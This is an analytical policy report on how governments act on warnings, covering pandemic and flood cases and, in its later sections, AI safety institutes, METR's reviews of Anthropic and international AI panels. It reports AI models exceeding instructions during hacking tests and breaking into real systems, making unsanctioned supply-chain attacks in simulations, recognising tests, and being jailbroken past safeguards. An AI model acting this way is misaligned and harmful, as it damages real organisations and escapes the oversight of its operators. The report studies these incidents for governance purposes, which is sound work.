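The review's generally favourable tone warrants caution because the Foresight unit commissioned it and many of the people who answered its questions had worked on the projects. But the reviewers were willing to criticise. Nearly four-fifths of survey respondents agreed that Foresight could do more to sustain a project's impact after completion, and the reviewers suggested reserving 30–40% of each project's budget for follow-up.

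### Warnings about war

Meyer, De Franco and Otto compared warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the EU and the OSCE, a European security organisation, received them. The warnings came from analysts and diplomats inside these governments and organisations, and from journalists and campaigners outside them.

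Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), names six main factors that shape whether a warning persuades:

- how hard the particular conflict was to diagnose
- how much was politically at stake for the recipient in that country
- the ability and credibility of the people warning from inside
- whether a small group of highly credible outsiders got involved
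- how many other problems were competing for attention
- the policy biases that decision makers already had

None of these factors is a formal rule, such as a deadline for a reply, partly because the research is about persuasion, which covers only the first two steps of uptake. Several of them still fit the pandemic cases. Preparing for a no-deal exit from the EU competed with the work on Exercise Cygnus, and credible outsiders could not press for action on findings they had never seen.

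Because several governments and organisations received warnings about the same conflict, the researchers could compare recipients while the danger stayed the same. But all four conflicts took place, so the sample includes none that a heeded warning prevented.

According to King's College London, Meyer says the study challenges accounts that blame decision makers' "lack of receptivity and political will". This objection is fair when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is before a war. It is a weaker defence of British ministers after Cygnus, because the government had tested its own plans in that exercise.

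### Foresight inside German ministries

A more recent study, *Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions* (Priebe, Veit and Warnke, 2024), examines what happens to foresight once a government has units to produce it. It draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 31 German federal officials, including at least one from every ministry. The government had 35 officials working mainly on foresight, and ministries were spending more than €10 million a year on it.

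The officials nevertheless described weak links between the foresight units and the people who draft laws. Often no ministry was responsible for a new problem that concerned several of them, and ministries resisted interference in their own subjects. One official compared foresight to a "king without a kingdom", which suggests why the work had so little effect. Priebe and colleagues conclude that units and budgets do not by themselves lead to forward-looking policy.

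The officials were also sceptical of binding rules on the use of foresight, including a reporting system like Finland's. They feared that such a rule would become a "paper tiger". The Finnish record partly supports them, since many of parliament's resolutions are too general to carry out. But officials have an obvious reason to dislike rules that would bind them. Priebe and colleagues, however, think that money, training and networks will achieve little without suitable rules. They did not measure effects on policy, so their study is better evidence about obstacles than about remedies.

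*Governing with Evidence* (2026), a special issue of fteval Journal, covers scientific advice in several European countries, South Africa and the EU. Its editors conclude that neither independence from politicians nor closeness to them guarantees influence. They add that none of the contributions gives a definite answer on whether governments take up the advice.

ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026) summarises a paper by Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni, who want foresight to use robust methods, suit local needs and include a wide range of people. They offer a framework but do not test whether such studies lead to more action. The OECD (2023) recommends senior sponsors, clear mandates, named responsibilities and legislation. This advice is sensible, but the evidence the OECD gives for it consists of examples.

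### The cases side by side

The table below scores 13 cases on eight features. Access means the warning reached someone who could order or fund the measure. Good timing means it arrived when a decision was due and there was still time to act. Openness means people outside government could read it. A plain "no" means no such arrangement existed, and a dash marks features that make little sense for a warning about something happening the same day.

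| Case | Owner | Access | Timing | Openness | Duty to respond | Tracking | Protected money | Trigger | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Cygnus | Partly: joint board | Partly: main finding not in minutes | Partly: time to act, other priorities | No: unpublished | No | No | No | No | Accepted in words, some tasks done |
| Exercise Alice | No: actions unassigned | Partly: department's board | Partly: time to act, no decision due | No: unpublished | No | No | No | No | Accepted in words |
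| *Future Flooding* | Yes: Defra | Yes: Defra and Treasury | Yes: strategy due | Yes: published | No | No: one-off reviews | No: three-year budget | No | Funded, later cut |
| Dutch Delta Programme | Yes: minister, with commissioner | Yes: cabinet | Yes: government asked | Yes: published | Yes: yearly, in parliament | Yes: inspections | Yes: Delta Fund | Yes: legal dyke standards | Sustained so far |
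| Hurricane Pam | No: three levels of government | Partly: emergency officials | No: plan unfinished | Partly: exercise public, plan not | No | No | No | No: bus deadline only proposed | Accepted in words, some ideas used |
| Ahr flood | Yes: district head | Partly: head mostly absent | Partly: hours | Yes: public warnings | – | – | – | No: e-mail without an order | Known, acted late |
| Valencia flood | Yes: regional minister | Yes: regional minister | Yes: half a day | Yes: public warning | – | – | – | No | Known, acted late |
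| Finnish resolutions | No: several ministries | Yes: prime minister | No: end of term | Yes: published | Yes: yearly | Yes: parliament | No | No | Mostly accepted in words |
| Chilean brain-data warning | Yes: senators drafted the change | Yes: senate | Yes: before wide use | Yes: public debate | No | No | No: none needed | No | Carried out |
| NTSB | Yes: named recipient | Yes: regulator or firm | Yes: after accidents | Yes: database | Yes: 90 days | Yes: NTSB | No | No | Mostly carried out |
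| GAO | Yes: named agency | Yes: agency and Congress | Yes: Congress asked | Yes: published | Yes: 180 days | Yes: GAO | No | No | Mostly carried out |
| British carbon budgets | Yes: secretary of state | Yes: parliament votes | Yes: 12 years ahead | Yes: published | Yes: yearly | Yes: committee | No | Partly: legal limit, courts | Sustained so far |
| British climate adaptation | Partly: many departments | Yes: ministers | Yes: five-year cycle | Yes: published | Yes: every two years | Yes: committee | No | No: ministers set the goals | Accepted in words, weak delivery |

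Crimson Contagion is missing because the American government had too little time to act on it. British public inquiries are missing because nobody knows how many of their recommendations governments have carried out.

### Features that separate the cases

Having an owner, meaning someone with clear sole responsibility, best separates the cases where governments acted from those where they didn't. In 11 of the 13 cases, the government had months or years to act. It funded or carried out the main measures in six of these, and all six had an owner. The other five had none, and Exercise Alice is the plainest example.

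All six of the stronger cases had access and openness, but so did the Finnish resolutions, the advice on climate adaptation and the red warning in Valencia, so these features are clearly not sufficient for action. They may well be necessary for most warnings, since a government cannot act on a warning that never reaches anyone with power. The pattern for good timing is similar but less clear.

Four of the six stronger cases had a duty to respond, compared with two of the five weaker ones. Every case with a duty to respond also had tracking, and no others did, so the table cannot show which feature matters more, or whether either matters without the other.

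The Finnish resolutions had both but no owner. Of the three features, *Future Flooding* had only an owner, yet the British government did more about floods than Finnish governments did about most of the resolutions. A duty to respond seems much less useful if the response doesn't assign the work to anyone.

Only the Dutch case has protected funding, so the table gives almost no evidence of its separate effect. But in both sustained cases, the law sets a numerical requirement. Dutch dykes have to meet a safety standard, and British emissions have to stay below a limit. By contrast, British ministers could cut flood spending after 2010 without breaching any comparable standard.

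The Ahr and Valencia cases had owners and public warnings but no trigger. A trigger matters most when there are only hours to act, and less in a ten-year building programme, where a budget and a timetable can largely replace it.

### Task size, convenience and recent disasters

The table has no column for cost, which may matter as much as any of the eight features. The Chilean amendment cost the state little, and many NTSB and GAO recommendations are for small changes. After Exercise Cygnus, officials finished a draft law but did not create extra capacity in social care. Both tasks came from the same exercise and went to the same board, so the board's features cannot explain the difference.

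Even small, cheap tasks can go undone. Health officials never completed the short briefing paper requested in Exercise Alice. Having an owner may help most with small tasks, which can otherwise be forgotten because nobody thinks they are important enough to follow up. For large tasks, the owner also needs money and the cooperation of other organisations.

Another rival explanation is that governments act on findings that are convenient. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues cite earlier research that found governments pay more attention to evidence that suits powerful people and supports existing beliefs. The same research suggests that it helps if a government can reverse the measure later. The flood study met nearly all the conditions listed in that research. A department that likes a finding will also be more willing to take ownership of it, so ownership may reflect existing support.

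Recent disasters only partly distinguish the cases where governments acted from those where they did not. Accidents or incidents lay behind most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations, and floods in 1998 and 2000 helped create the conditions for *Future Flooding*. But the Ahr had a record flood in 2016, a hurricane had narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998, and British officials held Exercise Alice after watching MERS spread in South Korea. Chile protected brain data without a disaster to prompt it.

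The comparison can still be misleading, because a disaster can produce both the institutions and the action, as the 1953 flood may have done in the Netherlands. A country that copied the Delta Fund without that history might get much less from it.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 is another reason for caution. It had an owner and quick access to the president, but the warning was a false alarm. Features that help a government act on a sound warning can also help it act too hastily, and the uptake column does not distinguish between the two.

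### How fragile the pattern is

Anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, which can bias the scores. The owner column is especially vulnerable because after a failure it is easy to conclude that responsibility was unclear. Before Covid, Matt Hancock thought the readiness board had the Cygnus work under control. An observer in 2018 might have agreed and entered "yes" in the owner column.

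Changing two debatable scores is enough to make the match between owners and stronger cases unremarkable. If six owners were assigned at random among the 11 slower cases, the chance that they would fall on exactly the six stronger ones is 1 in 462. But a more generous scorer might also give an owner to Cygnus and to climate adaptation, which has a lead department. Only three cases would then lack an owner, and the chance that all three would fall among the five weaker cases is about 6%. With eight features to try, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck is roughly 40%, if the features were independent.

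Selecting famous failures also affects the owner column. If a government quietly fixed the problems that another exercise had revealed, there was probably no inquiry to record who was responsible. There may be many undocumented successes that had no clear owner.

Another difference between the rows is that Exercise Alice is one event, while the NTSB row averages thousands of recommendations. Some of those recommendations were not acted on, even though they came from the same body and had the same public database and tracking as the ones that were, so institutional features can at most change how likely action is.

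### Did the features predict action?

For the cases here, nobody has tested whether these features predict action in the strict sense. That would require scoring the features before the outcome was known, then checking the scores against warnings that were not used to find the pattern. Clear ownership went with action in these cases, and the link is plausible because there is an obvious way for it to work, but the evidence does not justify putting a number on how much an owner improves the chances of action.

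A proper test is possible but would need far more than 13 cases. Suppose that having a named owner raises the share of recommendations carried out from 50% to 70%. A researcher would need about 90 recommendations with an owner and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Britain's new inquiry dashboards could supply some of these recommendations. A researcher could record each one's owner, cost and deadline now, then check in 2030 whether it was carried out.

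Researchers could also compare how the governments of Wales and England handle the same warnings. A 2015 law requires Welsh policymakers to consider the long term, and a Future Generations Commissioner monitors public bodies' progress, according to the OECD. England has no equivalent law. One early result is discouraging, because the Welsh law was already in force when Wales's pandemic board decided to wait for the British board, which never finished its work.

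## National AI institutes and outside evaluators

Most of what governments know about the dangers of frontier AI comes from specialists who test the models. Britain and the United States each have a public body that does this, and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, increasingly does similar work inside AI companies. All three need the companies' permission to test their models, and no law requires anyone to act on the findings.

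### The British institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI and the government agreed to share technical information more closely, in a memorandum that isn't legally binding.

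Access to models was poor at first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to early testing, but news reports the following April found that several had not yet allowed it. Access is much better now. The AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it tested OpenAI's model before release. The testers turned off the filters that normally block hacking so they could see what the model would attempt without them.

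The institute's findings can reach the top of government. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Which minister has to act is less clear. The institute's website places it in the science department, but *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), an October speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came from the Cabinet Office and a department for business, innovation, science and trade. Narayan is the obvious owner of AI policy, though a finding about hacking may require work by hospitals, councils and power companies, which the AI minister does not run.

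### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Commerce Department. It too began as a safety institute, but the commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, about an eighth of the British institute's budget a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release.

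CAISI's best-documented success is small. In July 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It could make the fix on its own and had a strong commercial reason to do so.

CAISI also publishes warnings about foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This warning is convenient for an American agency because it concerns a Chinese competitor, but it could still be correct.

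Nobody has a duty to answer CAISI's findings. Bills pending in Congress would create a regulator with legal powers in the same department.

### AI in risk assessments and exercises

British officials list AI as a chronic risk, so emergency planners mainly consider how it could make other emergencies worse. This makes sense for fraud or cyber-attacks, where AI strengthens a danger for which plans and staff already exist.

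The chronic list is less suited to an emergency caused by AI itself, such as an agent that escapes its operators' control. The science department's own register includes loss of control, but emergency planners across the country work from the national register. Adding a scored worst case to the national register would give them something to plan for and rehearse. The chronic list also suits slow change, whereas some AI abilities are changing quickly. In May 2026, the institute found that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, the AI minister told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

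American officials have held at least two exercises on AI. In June 2024 the federal cyber security agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for four hours to rehearse responding to a security incident involving an AI system. It held another exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. This follow-up was quicker and more public than that of the British pandemic exercises. But the sharing is voluntary, and CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025.

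No after-action report from a British exercise on an AI emergency appears to be public. The government promised new arrangements for responding to AI incidents in October 2026. A rehearsal would be the easiest way to find out whether they work.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The British institute also tested it, partly on puzzles in which a hacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

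A more realistic test simulated an attack on a company network that required 32 steps and typically took human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks without help once it had gained access, but cautioned that its simulated networks might be easier targets than real ones. The warning was well founded whatever happened next, because it was specific, rested on a test that others could examine, and stated its limits. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model soon completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

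The British government knew of the institute's results. Narayan cited its May findings in September, when he told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 12 October the government announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation and new incident response, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). Tech.eu reported in *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) that the minister also called on AI companies to do more about safety.

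The warning has now reached the second step of uptake, acceptance in words. Five months is fairly fast for a government to move from a test result to a package of measures, but it is also the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. If that trend held, models in October could complete tasks twice as long as those in the findings the minister had cited.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued an alert about AI and hacking. Software companies released security fixes at record rates in the following months, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The warnings don't fully explain the fixes, because AI was also finding many of the flaws.

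In early November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, was still warning that cyberattacks would rise (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Anyone who judged the earlier warnings by their outcome in September might have called them a false alarm.

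Those attacks do not confirm the institute's warning either. The NCSC attributed them largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks exploited old weaknesses. The institute had warned about what the most capable models could do, and its warning could be correct whether or not criminals had begun to use those models.

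### An incident in the institute's own tests

The institute itself was responsible for acting on one of its warnings, and could do so without a minister, a budget or another department. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had exceeded its instructions during a hacking test. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was then standard in its hacking tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

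The institute could not correct the models' behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute used entirely simulated scenarios to test it for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers the target trusts. Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute published the result on 28 September. Fewer of these attempts would presumably have succeeded with the filters on, but no rule required OpenAI to explain the increase or to show the institute that the attempts had become less frequent.

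### The December 2026 report on GPT-6

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder simulated company network. A security firm helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models could discover and exploit a route on their own.

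| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Small, weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

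Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty. The results are weaker evidence about real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. All twelve attempts were also on the same network, so whatever made it easier or harder than a real one affected every run.

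The NCSC responded on the day the report came out. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed their risks. The agency wants them to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice is practical, but it relies on thousands of organisations to act. A council with an old computer system and no spare staff may agree with it and still take weeks to install a fix.

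OpenAI had acted earlier, based on its own threshold. The company rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for instance, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It then strengthened the model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in tests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

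That cut the share of requests that got through from 41% to 8.5%, but it may still not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and treats risky ones more strictly, so the actual chance could be far lower.

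The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it about a week later with a Critical rating, and the institute published its results on 1 December. Ministers and OpenAI may have had the findings before the launch, but the public did not. OpenAI chose both the threshold and the response to crossing it, and the government had no trigger that could have delayed the release.

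It is too early to judge what the British government will do, because the report is only four days old. The agency that advises on cyber security has accepted the warning, but there has hardly been time for funding.

Parliament can press the government for an answer. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British controls on AI. Among them are the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reporting and stop a dangerous model. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January, but there is no such deadline for replying to the institute's own findings.

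### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit with no role in government, but it has seen material that few outsiders have. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of AI agents that companies use internally. The study examined the danger of agents running without their developers' control, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

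Anthropic also publishes its own assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The report bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

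METR's reviewers read a fuller internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The argument that risk is low therefore depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, and new models will weaken it.

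The public version of the report left out some of the evidence, including examples that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have reached that conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed only minor points of wording and method after its comments. This is to the company's credit, but the right to veto makes a set of published reviews hard to interpret, because outsiders would not know about a review that a company had stopped.

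METR later obtained better terms. Since 15 October, six of its staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

More access for evaluators did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts protected information that could help competitors. The concern is reasonable because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make AI progress faster. METR also published a table of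 the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed in how they described the effect of AI on the company's research speed. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic internally put the central estimate just below two but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but readers would probably have imagined a lower one.

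In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had both set this threshold and decided whether the models had reached it. METR's disagreement became public almost four months after mid-July.

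Companies sometimes act on METR's criticism. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the report had not adequately supported one of its conclusions, and METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. Like many of the recommendations that American transport and audit bodies see carried out, the change took little effort and one organisation could make it.

### How the three bodies score

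| Feature | British institute | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Partly: AI minister, but several departments must act | Partly: companies fix their own models | Partly: company under review |
| Access | Yes: ministers, prime minister and companies | Yes: Commerce Department and companies | Partly: one company's leaders, no formal route to government |
| Timing | Partly: tests before release, some results after | Partly: some tests before release | Partly: reviews months after the models |
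| Openness | Partly: chosen results | Partly: chosen results | Partly: conclusions, with some evidence removed |
| Duty to respond | No | No | No |
| Tracking | No | No | Partly: repeat reviews, if the company agrees |
| Protected money | No: ordinary budget | No: ordinary budget | No: donations |
| Trigger | No: only companies' own thresholds | No: only companies' own thresholds | Partly: Anthropic's own threshold |

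Others could reasonably score some of these differently, particularly for owners. An AI company clearly owns the safety of its model. But if the model helps criminals attack a hospital, the remedy may also involve the hospital, the health department and the police, and nobody has the job of making sure each does its part.

The British institute does better than Exercise Cygnus on access and openness, because ministers hear from it directly and anyone can read the December results. But in both cases, nobody had to accept or reject the findings by a deadline, or check the work afterwards.

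These scores date from before anyone knows how the warnings will turn out, so hindsight has had less chance to affect them than the scores for floods and pandemics.

### Does voluntary access produce better information?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that testers learn more from a company that wants to help. It can provide an unreleased model, remove the model's safeguards, explain strange results and let outsiders talk to its engineers. A company facing a legal demand may send only the minimum through its lawyers. Laws also have to specify in advance what companies must hand over, which is difficult when the most informative test may not have existed a year earlier.

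Some evidence supports this. METR's near-employee access goes well beyond a right to request documents. Cooperation can also uncover things nobody knew to ask for. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It discovered a fourth in August only because it was assembling records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

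Critics usually reply that a company can withdraw what it gives voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The new terms, which took effect after Gyges wrote in September, address the complaint about the veto but not the one about revocation.

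Missing some companies entirely is a bigger problem than the quality of any single review. Suppose, in an invented example, that eight careful companies have one serious safety problem each and two careless companies have four each, for a total of 16. If access is voluntary, the careful companies welcome evaluators, who find 90% of their problems, and the careless companies refuse. The evaluators then find about 7 of the 16 problems. If they had a legal right to examine all ten companies, they would find between 9 and 10, even if they caught only 60% of the problems at each. Real companies with more to hide also have more reason to refuse.

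The power to compel evidence can also encourage cooperation. American air accident investigators can issue subpoenas, but they usually invite the airline and the aircraft maker to join the investigation and contribute engineers. The companies have a reason to help because the investigators could demand the evidence anyway. An AI institute with a similar power might rarely need to use it.

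## International AI panels and the European Union's formal alerts

The British and American institutes depend on AI companies for access. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand evidence from the companies. The Act also lets a panel of scientists formally warn the Commission about a particular model. Two other scientific panels write about AI for governments worldwide and cover more subjects than the EU panel, but no government has to answer them.

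### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the review. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full control of the content. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), one of two short updates published between the main editions.

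An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The second edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how people can manage them. It makes no policy recommendations, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

The 2026 report's main message was that AI systems were improving rapidly but remained hard to control, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so testers could miss dangerous behaviour. Criminals were using AI in cyberattacks, but the experts thought fully automated attacks remained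 difficult because AI could not yet carry out long, multi-step tasks.

Two months after that last judgement, Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack. The target network was weakly defended, so the result does not prove the experts wrong. But a minister who relied on the February edition would have had outdated information by April.

There is little evidence that governments have used the report. Each full edition came out shortly before an international AI summit, and the official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said the findings would inform discussions at the summit in India, but this was only the publishers' stated intent. The Australian government has a web page about the report, *International AI safety report 2026*, which shows only that officials know of it. The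 best example is probably from California, where an expert group appointed by the governor cited the first edition in 2025, a few months before the state passed a law on frontier AI, though the group also drew on many other sources.

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, backed the first edition of the report but declined to back the second, despite the report's neutrality.

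### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution A/RES/79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments to receive the panel's findings. According to Fudan University, the panel is meant to give all 193 member states the same factual baseline, and the Dialogue gives them a place to discuss it. The resolution calls for one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

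The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel's first output was a 59-page preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026. It warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. It also warned that countries would not share the benefits fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and international cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The second warning is close to a recommendation, which suggests that it is hard to describe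 a problem without hinting at a remedy.

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July to hear the findings and discussed them under four groups of topics, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They'd had the 59-page report for five days, which is enough time to read it but hardly enough for a ministry to consult others and agree on what to do. The panel's next annual report will inform the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

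At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). That fairly describes the first step of uptake. He also told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations (2026)). As a political leader, he could urge action in a way the scientists' mandate did not allow, but like them, he could not require governments to reply.

### How an EU alert works

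The Commission appoints the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel, most of them academics, for two years at a time. They may not work for an AI provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The panel sends its warnings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *Article 90* of the Act sets out the procedure, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds more detailed rules.

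1. Members can start preparing a "qualified alert" on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for the alert.
3. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add any other relevant information.
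4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
5. If the Office decides to act, it informs a board of member states. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or ask the provider to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. Three panel members advise it.
6. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

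A model meets the conditions for systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model's capabilities do if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

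The Office must decide on an alert within two weeks, but it can decide to do nothing, and it may not have to explain why. The rules require it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information about a model, but not when it closes an alert. The panel's opinions and recommendations must be public unless they contain secrets, but the rules do not say whether this covers alerts.

The voting rule is demanding because it requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. If only 40 took part, 31 of them, or 78%, would have to agree. The panel may adopt a procedure that counts silence as consent, which would make a majority easier to reach. Requiring a majority should prevent some false alarms. But only a few members may be able to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and they would have to persuade dozens of colleagues from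 other fields.

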